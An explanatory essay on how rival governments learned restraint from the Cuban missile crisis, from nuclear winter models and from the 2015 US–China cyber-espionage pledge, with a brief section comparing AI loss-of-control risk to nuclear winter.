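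Each leader could see that the other was afraid. In a letter on 26 October, Khrushchev compared himself and Kennedy to men pulling on a knotted rope, who would soon make the knot too tight for either to untie. His fear was now common knowledge, unlike that of Soviet leaders in the 1950s, when Malenkov had to retract his public warning about nuclear war. But the letter took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, he announced it over Moscow radio, which was faster than sending a message through the embassies.

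### Cohen's theory of fear

In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), the political scientist Michael Cohen builds a general theory on Khrushchev's experience. Cohen argues that a country that acquires nuclear weapons often becomes more aggressive, then calms down once its leader learns how dangerous nuclear threats are. In this theory, leaders learn the danger by fearing an imminent nuclear war, which means they must expect massive destruction within hours or days.

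The first part of Cohen's theory, set out in his doctoral dissertation *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force* (2012), traces the aggression to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes most easily to mind. Leaders assume that weapons with enormous destructive power must also give them enormous power to coerce. They credit their threats with results that had other causes, and because they remember their own threats best, they overrate the chance that the next one will work. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with rocket attacks he could not have carried out. They withdrew, mainly under American financial pressure, but his son Sergei recalled him learning that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect". Khrushchev later issued ultimatums over Berlin.

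The second part explains the restraint. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, relies on psychological experiments in which people who had looked at frightening images, such as pictures of snakes, took fewer risks in later choices. The effect is weak in people who believe they have no control over what frightens them, because caution would not help them. Leaders in a nuclear crisis have partial control, so Cohen expects fear to make them careful, even in matters unrelated to the crisis.

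Cohen doubts that anything milder would work. In his view, leaders do not learn this lesson from reading history or from knowing in general how a nuclear war might start. They have to have felt the catastrophe coming. This is a stricter condition than the strong reading of the case against learning, which requires only a visible catastrophe or near-catastrophe. Khrushchev's earlier career gives this view some support, since his sleepless nights in 1953 did not stop him from spending years exploiting other people's fear of nuclear weapons.

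Cohen's three main examples follow the same sequence:

| Leader | Challenge to a rival | Sign of fear | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikita Khrushchev | Berlin ultimatums; missiles in Cuba | Said on 30 October 1962 that they had been "truly on the verge of war" | No new missiles in Cuba; no new Berlin ultimatum |
| Mao Zedong | Ambush of Soviet troops on a disputed river island, March 1969 | Moved China's leaders out of Beijing; put missile forces on their highest alert | Measures to prevent border conflict; no further attacks on Soviet positions |
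| Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan | Support for insurgents in Kashmir; the Kargil War against India, 1999 | Hardly slept in late May 2002, when India threatened to invade | Secret talks with India; fewer deaths in Kashmir |

In 2015 Cohen answered the realist objection that these countries merely ran into stronger opposition. He argued that the balance of forces hardly changed when the challenges stopped, and that Kennedy could not have prevented Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba again. The existence of nuclear weapons cannot explain the change either, since they existed before it. *When Proliferation Causes Peace* also tests two theories of rational learning. According to Kang's review, the first predicts that leaders will learn caution from earlier nuclear powers, but this does not explain why they were aggressive at all. The second predicts that they will stop once an opponent has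 shown its resolve by making some sacrifice, but several of them kept going.

Kang finds the theory better than competing ones but also points to its weaknesses. Few countries have nuclear weapons, so the theory rests on a handful of cases. Cohen explains how fear leads to restraint but says much less about how an opponent's actions lead to fear. Leaders have to realise that war is near, and they depend on intelligence officers, soldiers, allies and the press to tell them.

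The Pakistani case is the weakest of the three. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Musharraf was also under American pressure to rein in the insurgents. Cohen replies that Musharraf made no meaningful concessions to that pressure, but this also casts doubt on how much he changed. As evidence of fear, Cohen cites Pakistan's English-language newspapers, which covered the crisis about eight times as heavily in late May as they had the attack on India's parliament the previous December. That is better evidence of public alarm than of Musharraf's own fear. Cohen's earlier article, *How Nuclear South Asia Is Like Cold War Europe*, claimed only that Musharraf "may have" changed course out of fear. Whatever he learned did not bind his successors. The Friday Times' *Strategic Stability and Deterrence in South Asia* lists another escalation with India in 2019, and in May 2025 the two countries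 attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days.

The sample is also skewed, because every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear war. Historians can study only leaders whose fear, or luck, was enough to prevent one. If fear had ever driven a leader to strike first, there might be few survivors to record it. Cohen takes this possibility seriously and warns the United States against creating a crisis to teach a nuclear-armed Iran a lesson, because leaders who expect to be overthrown may feel they have no control left and use their weapons.

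### What the governments did together

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union and not only hope for a change in Moscow's. He said nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an opponent "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war", which was close to the choice Khrushchev had faced the previous October. He announced new test ban talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not resume atmospheric tests unless others did. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Khrushchev praised it to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman. Two weeks later, though, Kennedy told a huge crowd in West Berlin that people who thought the West could work with the communists were wrong, and mocked them for it.

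The two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June to set up a direct communications link, the hotline, which opened at the end of August. It was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side sent text in its own language, which reduced the risk of mishearing and gave leaders time to think. The idea predated 1962, but the crisis made it urgent. People cite the hotline as the precedent for the channel on AI incidents that the United States announced in 2026.

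The crisis had taught both governments how hard it was to explain themselves in a hurry, so they could agree on the hotline without trusting each other's aims or giving up any weapons. When Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war in June 1967, the superpowers used it to tell each other what their fleets in the Mediterranean were doing.

### Lessons about strength

Soviet officials also drew a lesson about the need for military strength. Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, negotiated the details of the missile withdrawal with Kennedy's representative, John McCloy. American diplomats later recalled Kuznetsov saying that the Soviet Union would keep its word but would never let itself be caught in such a position again, though accounts differ on his exact words. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 ten years later, when the United States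 had 1,054.

The humiliation in Cuba was only one cause of the Soviet missile build-up. The Soviet military had approved work on one of its main heavy missiles in the spring of 1962, before Khrushchev sent anything to Cuba, and most of the build-up took place under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced him in October 1964. But the crisis strengthened those in Moscow who wanted the missiles and made Khrushchev's cheaper methods of bluff and surprise look reckless, and his colleagues held Cuba against him when they removed him.

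This is hard to fit into the theory of Cohen, who predicts caution and mostly finds it. The same fear that made the Soviet leaders less willing to provoke a crisis made them more determined to be strong in the next one. In an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *Back from the Brink* (2011), Stephen Weil compares explanations of Khrushchev's conduct based on the nuclear balance, his quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics, and concludes that the crisis changed Khrushchev's beliefs. Weil distinguishes such a change from adaptation, a change of tactics much like Nye's simple learning. Adaptation explains a good deal about the Soviet leadership as a whole, which stopped gambling from a weak position and worked to become stronger.

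Americans came away from the crisis more confident in standing firm. The first accounts showed "a heroic president and his brother making the aggressive Soviets back down", in the words of *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, and officials still claimed a victory in the memoirs they published from the 1970s on.

The secrecy of the Jupiter trade helped sustain that story. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within months, but that Washington could not say so publicly. A handful of advisers knew, but Vice-President Lyndon Johnson did not. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited the bargain out of Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1988 that by keeping the secret he and the others had misled "our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our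 allies" into thinking that standing firm had been enough.

When Johnson became president in November 1963, after Kennedy's assassination, he knew only the public version of how the crisis had ended. Cyrus Vance, his deputy defence secretary, later recalled that officials had expected gradual pressure to work in Vietnam because they thought it had worked over Cuba. The United States had many other reasons for fighting in Vietnam, and officials who knew about the trade also supported the war. Still, people who didn't know about the trade could learn only that the Soviet Union had given way, not that a compromise had helped to end the crisis.

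Cuba and North Korea drew their own conclusions from the crisis. Castro's government was angry that Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles without consulting it, according to documents from the Wilson Center. In December 1962, North Korea's leaders decided to rely more on their own defences, and a Cold War International History Project bulletin traces the effects of the crisis through to the early North Korean nuclear programme.

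### Dangers that came to light decades later

Kennedy and his advisers did not know about some of the most dangerous weapons in Cuba. Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, the Soviet force had short-range tactical nuclear weapons that could be used against an invading army on the beaches. The Miami Herald puts the number of tactical warheads at 98. Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, counts another 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles and 24 that never left their ship, meant for longer-range missiles, which brings the total to 158.

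The first warheads arrived on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 flight that began the crisis, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). American aircraft photographed the storage bunkers, but analysts decided that these could not hold nuclear weapons because they saw no guard posts or extra fences, according to other Archive documents. The analysts also saw launchers that could fire either nuclear or conventional rockets, which gave them grounds for suspicion but no proof. They missed one of the six launch positions for the larger missiles, and its crews could have fired at the United States after an American air strike, according to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center.

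The danger continued after the settlement. Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so the Americans checked the withdrawal from the air and the sea, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November while the tactical warheads were still on the island. Moscow had meant to leave them there secretly, and the Cubans wanted to keep them. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, told Castro on 22 November that they had to go, in a four-hour meeting that the National Security Archive has documented. The warheads left on 1 December. Khrushchev's government had given up weapons that the Americans did not know about. It acted out of worry about what Castro might do with them, without a visible danger or American pressure.

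General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet operation, revealed at a conference in Havana in January 1992 that the tactical warheads had been in Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had spent part of October 1962 planning an invasion. He learned at the conference that the Soviet defenders could have used nuclear weapons against it.

The story of the submarine B-59 took still longer to come out. On 27 October American destroyers hunted it near the blockade line and dropped small signalling charges to force it to surface. The National Security Archive describes extreme heat and failing equipment aboard the Soviet submarines, which each carried a nuclear torpedo. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that they were also unaware of the torpedo on another submarine,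 which the navy forced up on 31 October.

How close the Soviet submarine B-59 came to firing is uncertain. In 2002 newspapers reported that only a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had prevented an attack, and the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the director of the National Security Archive as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Arkhipov's own account, given at a Moscow conference in 1997, supports a more careful claim. The Archive says it "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* reports that American tactics had blinded and disorientated the captain, who panicked. Nobody can say what the captain would have done without Arkhipov, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any control over it.

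### Learning from a partial picture

Kennedy and Khrushchev learned from a real danger, but they saw only part of it. Khrushchev gave way partly because the Soviet leaders believed an attack was near. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that on 28 October a false report of another Kennedy television address helped to convince them of this. Kennedy avoided an invasion because he feared what would happen in Berlin, but the first nuclear explosions might well have been on Cuban beaches. Both men rightly concluded that they should not go near war again, though their evidence was wrong or incomplete in important respects.

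The hidden dangers of the crisis mattered more for people who had to judge it by its outcome. They thought it had been well managed because Kennedy had applied pressure step by step and the Soviets had removed the missiles. But a submarine captain Kennedy had never heard of could have taken events out of his control, and the evidence for that was in Soviet files and the memories of Soviet officers. Rivals can become overconfident when they don't notice near misses.

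The two sides drew their shared lessons within a year, while the build-up of Soviet missiles took a decade. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had felt the fear of the crisis, were both out of office within two years. Their successors, Johnson and Brezhnev, had also lived through it at the top of their governments, and neither they nor the leaders who followed them repeated Khrushchev's gamble of secretly placing missiles next to a rival. But in October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops. Formal limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972, when Moscow could bargain as an equal, so realism can explain that treaty as easily as learning can.

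Veterans and scholars of the crisis met again in Havana for its fortieth anniversary. According to the Arms Control Association, two of the organisers, James Blight and Tom Blanton, wanted people to treat 27 October 1962 as "a kind of virtual 'Hiroshima'", so that they would learn from it what they would have learned from a real catastrophe. McNamara, who had left the Pentagon 34 years earlier, said "We're damn lucky to be here" when summing up the crisis.

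## Nuclear winter, a danger known only from models

The warheads and torpedoes that Kennedy did not know about in 1962 were physical objects that the world heard about once Soviet officers talked. Scientists know about nuclear winter, the cooling of the Earth that smoke from burning cities might cause, only from theory, computer models and comparisons with volcanoes, forest fires and the cities that burned in the Second World War. If rivals can learn restraint only from a danger they have seen, the United States and the Soviet Union should not have learned any from nuclear winter.

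### How burning cities could cool the Earth

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, trace the steps from the first explosion to the change in climate. The heat of a nuclear explosion sets fire to anything flammable within range. Where fuel is plentiful and wind is light, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and sends a column of smoke high into the atmosphere.

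The effect of the smoke depends heavily on how high it rises. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but almost no rain falls in the stratosphere above, so soot can stay there for years. Because soot is black, it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. It also spreads around the globe. Fine soot blocks sunlight much better than it blocks the heat that the ground gives off, so the surface cools. Less rain falls, harvests fail, and people may starve in countries that no bomb has hit.

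To estimate the soot in the stratosphere, researchers in effect multiply five quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose each of the five factors could be half or double its best estimate. If all the errors pointed the same way, the true amount could be 32 times the central estimate or 1/32 of it. Errors rarely line up like that, but careful people who agree on the physics can still reach very different answers.

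### The 1983 paper and its critics

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first study of the smoke from such fires, but they did not work out how it would affect temperatures. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so in *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* on 23 December 1983, by adapting models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. In their main scenario, a Soviet–American war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to around −20°C after about a month and stayed below normal for some 300 days. In many of the larger wars they simulated, average daylight fell to a few per cent of its usual level.

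They also calculated that about 100 megatons might be enough if the bombs fell on major city centres. The smoke over the hemisphere would then have an average optical depth of more than 2 for weeks. Optical depth measures how much a layer dims direct sunlight, and a depth of 2 lets through about 14 per cent (e^(−2)) when the sun is directly overhead. A hundred megatons was 2 per cent of the main scenario. The American war plan of 1960 had called for more than twenty times as much, though not all of it on cities. If the calculation was right, both governments had been living with this danger for decades without knowing it.

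In *Foreign Affairs*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) called for cutting strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, low enough to make a climatic catastrophe impossible. Even a first strike that destroyed every enemy missile might ruin the attacker's harvests.

He and his colleagues took the theory to the public before *Science* had printed it. ABC News covered it on 31 October, and critics faulted them for the publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one participant's guess that the American invasion of Grenada that month had helped the theory get coverage, because the military had kept reporters from covering the invasion and they "had to come back and write about something else".

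There were also scientific objections to the 1983 model. It was one-dimensional, following a single column of air, so it could not show winds carrying ocean warmth over the land. It also handled rain crudely, although rain determines how much smoke stays in the air. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described their original figures, which had put the average cooling over land at 10 to 25°C, as first-order estimates.

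In June 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published the best-known correction, *Nuclear winter reappraised*. Three-dimensional models like theirs, which included winds and oceans, generally produced milder cooling. The writer Matt Ridley, who is hostile to the theory, quotes Schneider's judgement that its "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", and concludes that the theory was effectively dead by 1986.

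That goes too far, because crops can fail after a much smaller drop in temperature than Sagan's group predicted. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Malone cites a three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, published in 1985. They concluded that a major nuclear war could put most of the world's population at risk of starvation.

Some of the strongest opposition came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, who had earlier played down the risk of fallout, called Sagan a "propagandizer". But *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Teller argued the science was too uncertain to settle the question and did not directly contradict the prediction of cooling. A 1983 study by scientists at his own laboratory had reached a similar result, estimating that a full-scale war would cut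 the light reaching the surface of the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more (Portside, *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, 2024).

### Soviet models and what Washington made of them

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published a simulation in September 1983 that, unlike the American paper, covered the whole globe in three dimensions. Their work was only partly independent confirmation of the American findings. They had adapted an obsolete American climate model, and Aleksandrov also studied nuclear winter on American supercomputers (Pulitzer Center, *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War*, 2016). American analysts who read the Soviet papers found that the war scenarios and soot figures came from the Western studies. The Soviet researchers had therefore tested how a given amount of smoke would affect the climate, but not whether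 a war would produce that much smoke.

Washington also could not tell whether Soviet leaders believed the results. American intelligence analysts knew a good deal about Soviet research and public statements, but they wrote in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (December 1984, available from The Black Vault) that the leaders' "private, personal perceptions" were not known. Three months later, the Pentagon told Congress that Moscow was repeating American analysis back to the United States and exploiting it for propaganda. Although scientists from both countries were discussing the same calculations in public, the danger was still not common knowledge between the governments.

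Deterrence made this harder to correct. A threat to use nuclear weapons is less credible if the enemy thinks you fear that smoke from your own attack would cause a nuclear winter. Each government therefore had a reason to hope that its rival believed in nuclear winter, and to appear unconvinced itself.

### Simulations since 2007

Scientists published little on the subject between the mid-1990s and 2007, when several veterans of the 1980s returned to it with modern climate models. Stenchikov was now working with the American Alan Robock. They and their colleagues simulated a war between Russia and the United States with the smaller arsenals of the day, and another between India and Pakistan with about a hundred bombs of Hiroshima's size. These are the main results, mostly as Scouras and his co-authors report them:

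| Study | War | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Turco's group, 1983 | United States–Soviet Union, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20°C after a month; below normal for 300 days |
| Robock's group, 2007 | United States–Russia | 7–8°C colder for years; still 4°C colder after a decade |
| Robock's group, 2007 | India–Pakistan | Land 1–2°C colder for years; 10 per cent less rain and snow |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India–Pakistan | 1.1°C colder in the first year, 1.6°C at worst |
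| Los Alamos, 2018 | India–Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years; no nuclear winter |
| Livermore, 2020 | India–Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than Mills's group found |

Researchers at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, simulated the same war as Michael Mills and his colleagues, using the same climate model. But they assumed less fuel, and their simulated fire did not become a firestorm, so less soot reached the stratosphere. Robock and two co-authors replied that such a fire was not typical of a crowded Indian or Pakistani city.

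Ross, a historian, thinks the scientists divide according to who employs them. University and civilian researchers tend to find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, stress uncertainty and milder outcomes. The pattern is real, but it doesn't settle how much of Karachi would burn, and Livermore's scientists do not fit it well. Their 1983 study supported the theory, and the results of their 2020 study fell between those of the two camps.

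Congress asked for an independent review in 2021. The result, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four wars for future researchers to model, using 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how cold any of these wars would make the Earth. It found especially large uncertainties in how cities burn and in how people, markets and governments would react. According to Ross, the studies it reviewed largely agree that the whole Earth will cool substantially if a great deal of smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether that much smoke would get there.

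A United Nations panel is now studying the question and will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study and that the United States abstained.

### Whether nuclear winter changed policy

The best evidence that nuclear winter models moved leaders to act comes from Gorbachev, who recalled in a 2000 interview that the Russian and American models had been a great stimulus to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* goes further and calls the fear of nuclear winter one of the driving forces that led the American and Russian leaders to agree to cut their arsenals. The historian Paul Rubinson finds in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) that the theory influenced the American debate and also resonated in the Soviet Union.

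Gorbachev was recalling his motives some fifteen years later, and nuclear winter was not the only one. The Soviet economy could not easily bear the cost of the arms race, and the Chernobyl disaster, in his second year in power, was a visible nuclear catastrophe. The theory of nuclear winter also cannot have inspired the best-known line of his 1985 statement with Reagan, that a nuclear war cannot be won, because Reagan was using that line before Sagan's group published.

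American officials took the science more seriously than their public doubts suggest. A Defense Nuclear Agency briefing in February 1984 referred to "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 government study projected severe disruption of food supplies, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Congress's auditors, in a 1986 report in the Archive's files, described it as a plausible theory with "numerous uncertainties".

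Yet the prospect of nuclear winter barely changed American policy. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, told Congress that the possible effects "only strengthen the basic imperative" of existing policy, which was to prevent nuclear war. He strongly rejected the idea that fear of the climatic effects would restrain Soviet leaders and so allow the United States to relax its deterrent. That year an outside report raised doubts about targeting and civil defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* quotes a spokesman for the civil defence agency admitting that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications".

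Ross writes that Pentagon assessments have covered only the prompt military effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. War plans are secret, so planners may have made changes that outsiders cannot see. But the superpowers' 1991 treaty still allowed each of them 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, far more than Sagan wanted.

Scouras and colleagues say interest faded because the Cold War ended, the proposed remedies were impractical, and the mixture of science and politics put people off. Weinberger's answer suggests another reason. Both governments were already trying to avoid a nuclear war, so officials could accept that nuclear winter was possible without changing policy. Only someone who believed a nuclear war could be fought and won would have had to change course.

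### AI and nuclear winter

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following February, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the nuclear comparison in a CISAC essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They argued that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous. They preferred to compare AI to nuclear winter, a disruption of global systems whose uncertain effects set off further effects.

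The comparison holds in some respects. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter or an AI catastrophe, so people who fear either one have to reason from models or extrapolate from smaller events. In both cases, the organisations with the best information have a stake in the answer. Both dangers could also reach countries that had no part in causing them.

But the essay's examples are more like fallout than nuclear winter. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack write about disinformation, polarisation and fake media, which people can already observe. People disagree about how much harm these problems do and how much of it AI causes. Similarly, scientists in the 1950s could measure strontium in milk but could not count its victims.

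The comparison with nuclear winter works better for loss of control, but important differences remain. Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter accept the same mechanism, and they could narrow their disagreement by measuring how much fuel a city contains and how high its smoke would rise. Researchers who disagree about loss of control have no agreed mechanism, and some doubt that one exists. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised on Cold War nuclear strategy, described how his team set out to test AI's potential to cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It is also doubtful that a nuclear winter would kill everyone, but scientists can describe step by step how one would happen.

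Nuclear winter also has only one trigger, a nuclear war, which governments would recognise and already wanted to avoid. AI companies would more likely cause a loss of control through their ordinary work of building and selling more capable systems, and that work might become dangerous without anyone noticing. Washington and Beijing could not answer such a warning as Weinberger did, by pointing to a policy they already had. They would have to slow down or restrict something they both want, so a similar degree of doubt would probably make them even more reluctant to act.

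AI is easier to study than nuclear winter in one respect, because engineers can run an AI system in a controlled setting and observe what it does, whereas researchers cannot burn a city to measure the soot. However, the engineers' results apply to the systems they have tested, and the worst fears concern systems that nobody has built yet.

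## Cyber attacks and the US–China agreement of 2015

A nuclear winter would be a single enormous catastrophe, whereas cyber attacks happen every day, are usually small, and often go unnoticed by their victims. In 2011 Nye asked what the nuclear age could teach governments about cyber security, and admitted that at first glance the answer seemed to be nothing, because the technologies were too different.

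### Nye's comparison of nuclear and cyber dangers

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a hacker can hide destructive code in a country's infrastructure for a long time, and investigators may struggle to trace it even after it has caused damage. Nye also thought that cyber attacks, unlike nuclear weapons, did not threaten a country's existence. He borrowed a comparison from the analyst Martin Libicki, who wrote that losing computer networks could return the economy to the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age. An attacker can do cyber damage in small amounts over months, whereas even the smallest nuclear explosion crosses a line that everyone recognises. Few groups could obtain nuclear material, but almost anyone can cheaply rent a network of hijacked computers.

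The harm to people was also small. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) quotes a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and two co-authors, who wrote, "No one has ever been killed by a cyber capability." Perkovich and Levite warn readers to be particularly careful about which lessons of the nuclear era carry forward.

Nye pointed out that companies have a financial reason to keep quiet about break-ins, which can damage their reputation and share price. Reliable figures were therefore scarce, and the danger was harder to see. But defenders could study a steady stream of small, real attacks by hackers, criminals and spies, an advantage that nuclear strategists never had. Nobody had yet seen a cyber war, which Nye defined as hostile acts in cyberspace with effects comparable to major violence.

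Nye wrote that there had been no major cyber crisis, only hints of one, such as the attacks that flooded Estonian and Georgian websites with traffic and the Stuxnet program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Some experts thought companies would not pay for proper security until something bad happened. Nye thought rivals could also learn from repeated dealings with each other, and gave Chinese industrial espionage as an example. Spying breaks no explicit rule of international law, and China gained far more from it than it lost, so it had little reason to stop. If each side punished the other's thefts and rewarded its restraint with cooperation, the two might in time settle on limits, as governments had sometimes done with ordinary spying. Talks about red lines would help keep retaliation from becoming permanent.

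Nye expected agreements to be easiest on criminals and terrorists, whom both governments wanted to stop, and to take longer on espionage. He also suggested breaking up the vague word "attacks" into specific acts and dealing with them one by one. Four years later Washington and Beijing took this approach, but the act they chose was a form of espionage.

### Naming the hackers

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of theft from businesses to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. A Chinese spokesman called such accusations irresponsible. President Obama raised the issue with Xi Jinping that June, but by then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked documents about American spying, which weakened Washington's case.

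On 19 May 2014, American prosecutors announced charges against five officers of the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and six victims, hacked between 2006 and 2014. In 2010, one officer allegedly stole pipe designs from the nuclear company Westinghouse while it was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. In 2012, another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar panel maker SolarWorld, including details of its costs and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese manufacturers. Prosecutors also claimed the unit had lent an officer to a state-owned company to build a secret database on the steel industry.

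The indictment could not settle the matter, because the officers were in China and would probably never face trial. Investigators of such attacks also never find a "smoking gun", according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). They piece together clues such as language settings in the code, the hours the hackers keep and the kind of data they want, some of which a careful attacker can fake. Still, Americans could now read about named people, dates and stolen files.

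Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported that Beijing reacted angrily, summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues. In the short run, exposing the hackers reduced contact between the two governments.

Washington kept adding pressure. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed him to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. On 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The press was reporting that his officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies, and Xi was due in Washington the following week for his first state visit. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that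 Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed the visit.

### The pledge of 25 September 2015

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) contains the text of the agreement. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Ministers would meet twice a year to check how well each side was answering the other's requests for help with investigations, and the two governments would set up a hotline for disputes.

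The pledge left both governments free to hack for national security, which the United States did on a large scale. That summer the US government had disclosed that hackers, whom officials suspected of working for China, had stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. This was the nearest thing to a cyber crisis between the two countries, and the pledge did not cover it. Whether a theft broke the pledge also depended on the thief's intent, which outsiders can rarely prove. Someone who steals the design of a navigation system may want it for a missile, a commercial product or both.

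The two presidents did not agree on what had happened. Obama told reporters that his government did not steal secrets for commercial gain, so by his account the United States was only promising to continue as before. Xi said that China strongly opposed and fought such theft, without admitting to any. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recounted that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama said that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept the option of sanctions.

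### Did the pledge reduce hacking?

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016) reported FireEye's finding that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. Segal and Laskai give the study's monthly totals as 60 in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye had examined 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were working in China or for Chinese interests, and 182 of these intrusions were into the networks of American organisations.

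But FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. It noticed a further drop in the weeks before Xi's visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The version of the Reuters story on NDTV calls this the most dramatic part of the fall, though FireEye itself stressed that intrusions were already declining. The early start counts against the pledge as the main cause. It does not rule out American pressure, because the indictment came in May 2014, just before the numbers turned. Changes inside China came at about the same time:

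| Date | American exposure and pressure | Changes in China |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2013 | Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 | Xi's campaign against corrupt officials |
| February 2014 | – | Xi takes charge of a new group on internet security |
| May–August 2014 | Charges against the five officers, then against the businessman Su Bin | New army centre for cyber intelligence |
| April 2015 | Order allowing sanctions | – |
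| September 2015 | Reports of imminent sanctions, then the pledge | – |
| December 2015 | – | Xi places the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force |

FireEye thought all of this had contributed. Xi wanted tighter control of the army and an end to officials using state resources for their own purposes, and freelance hacking by soldiers was an obvious target. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought embarrassment over his company's 2013 report and the indictment mattered more. He had an interest in that explanation, but the timing is consistent with it. There was only one decline, and several possible causes came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

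FireEye's count has limits because the company could see only the networks of its customers and of victims who asked for its help. It counted intrusions under way each month, so the total could fall if companies removed intruders faster, even if just as many got in. According to Segal and Laskai, experts also warned that Chinese hackers might have become harder to catch.

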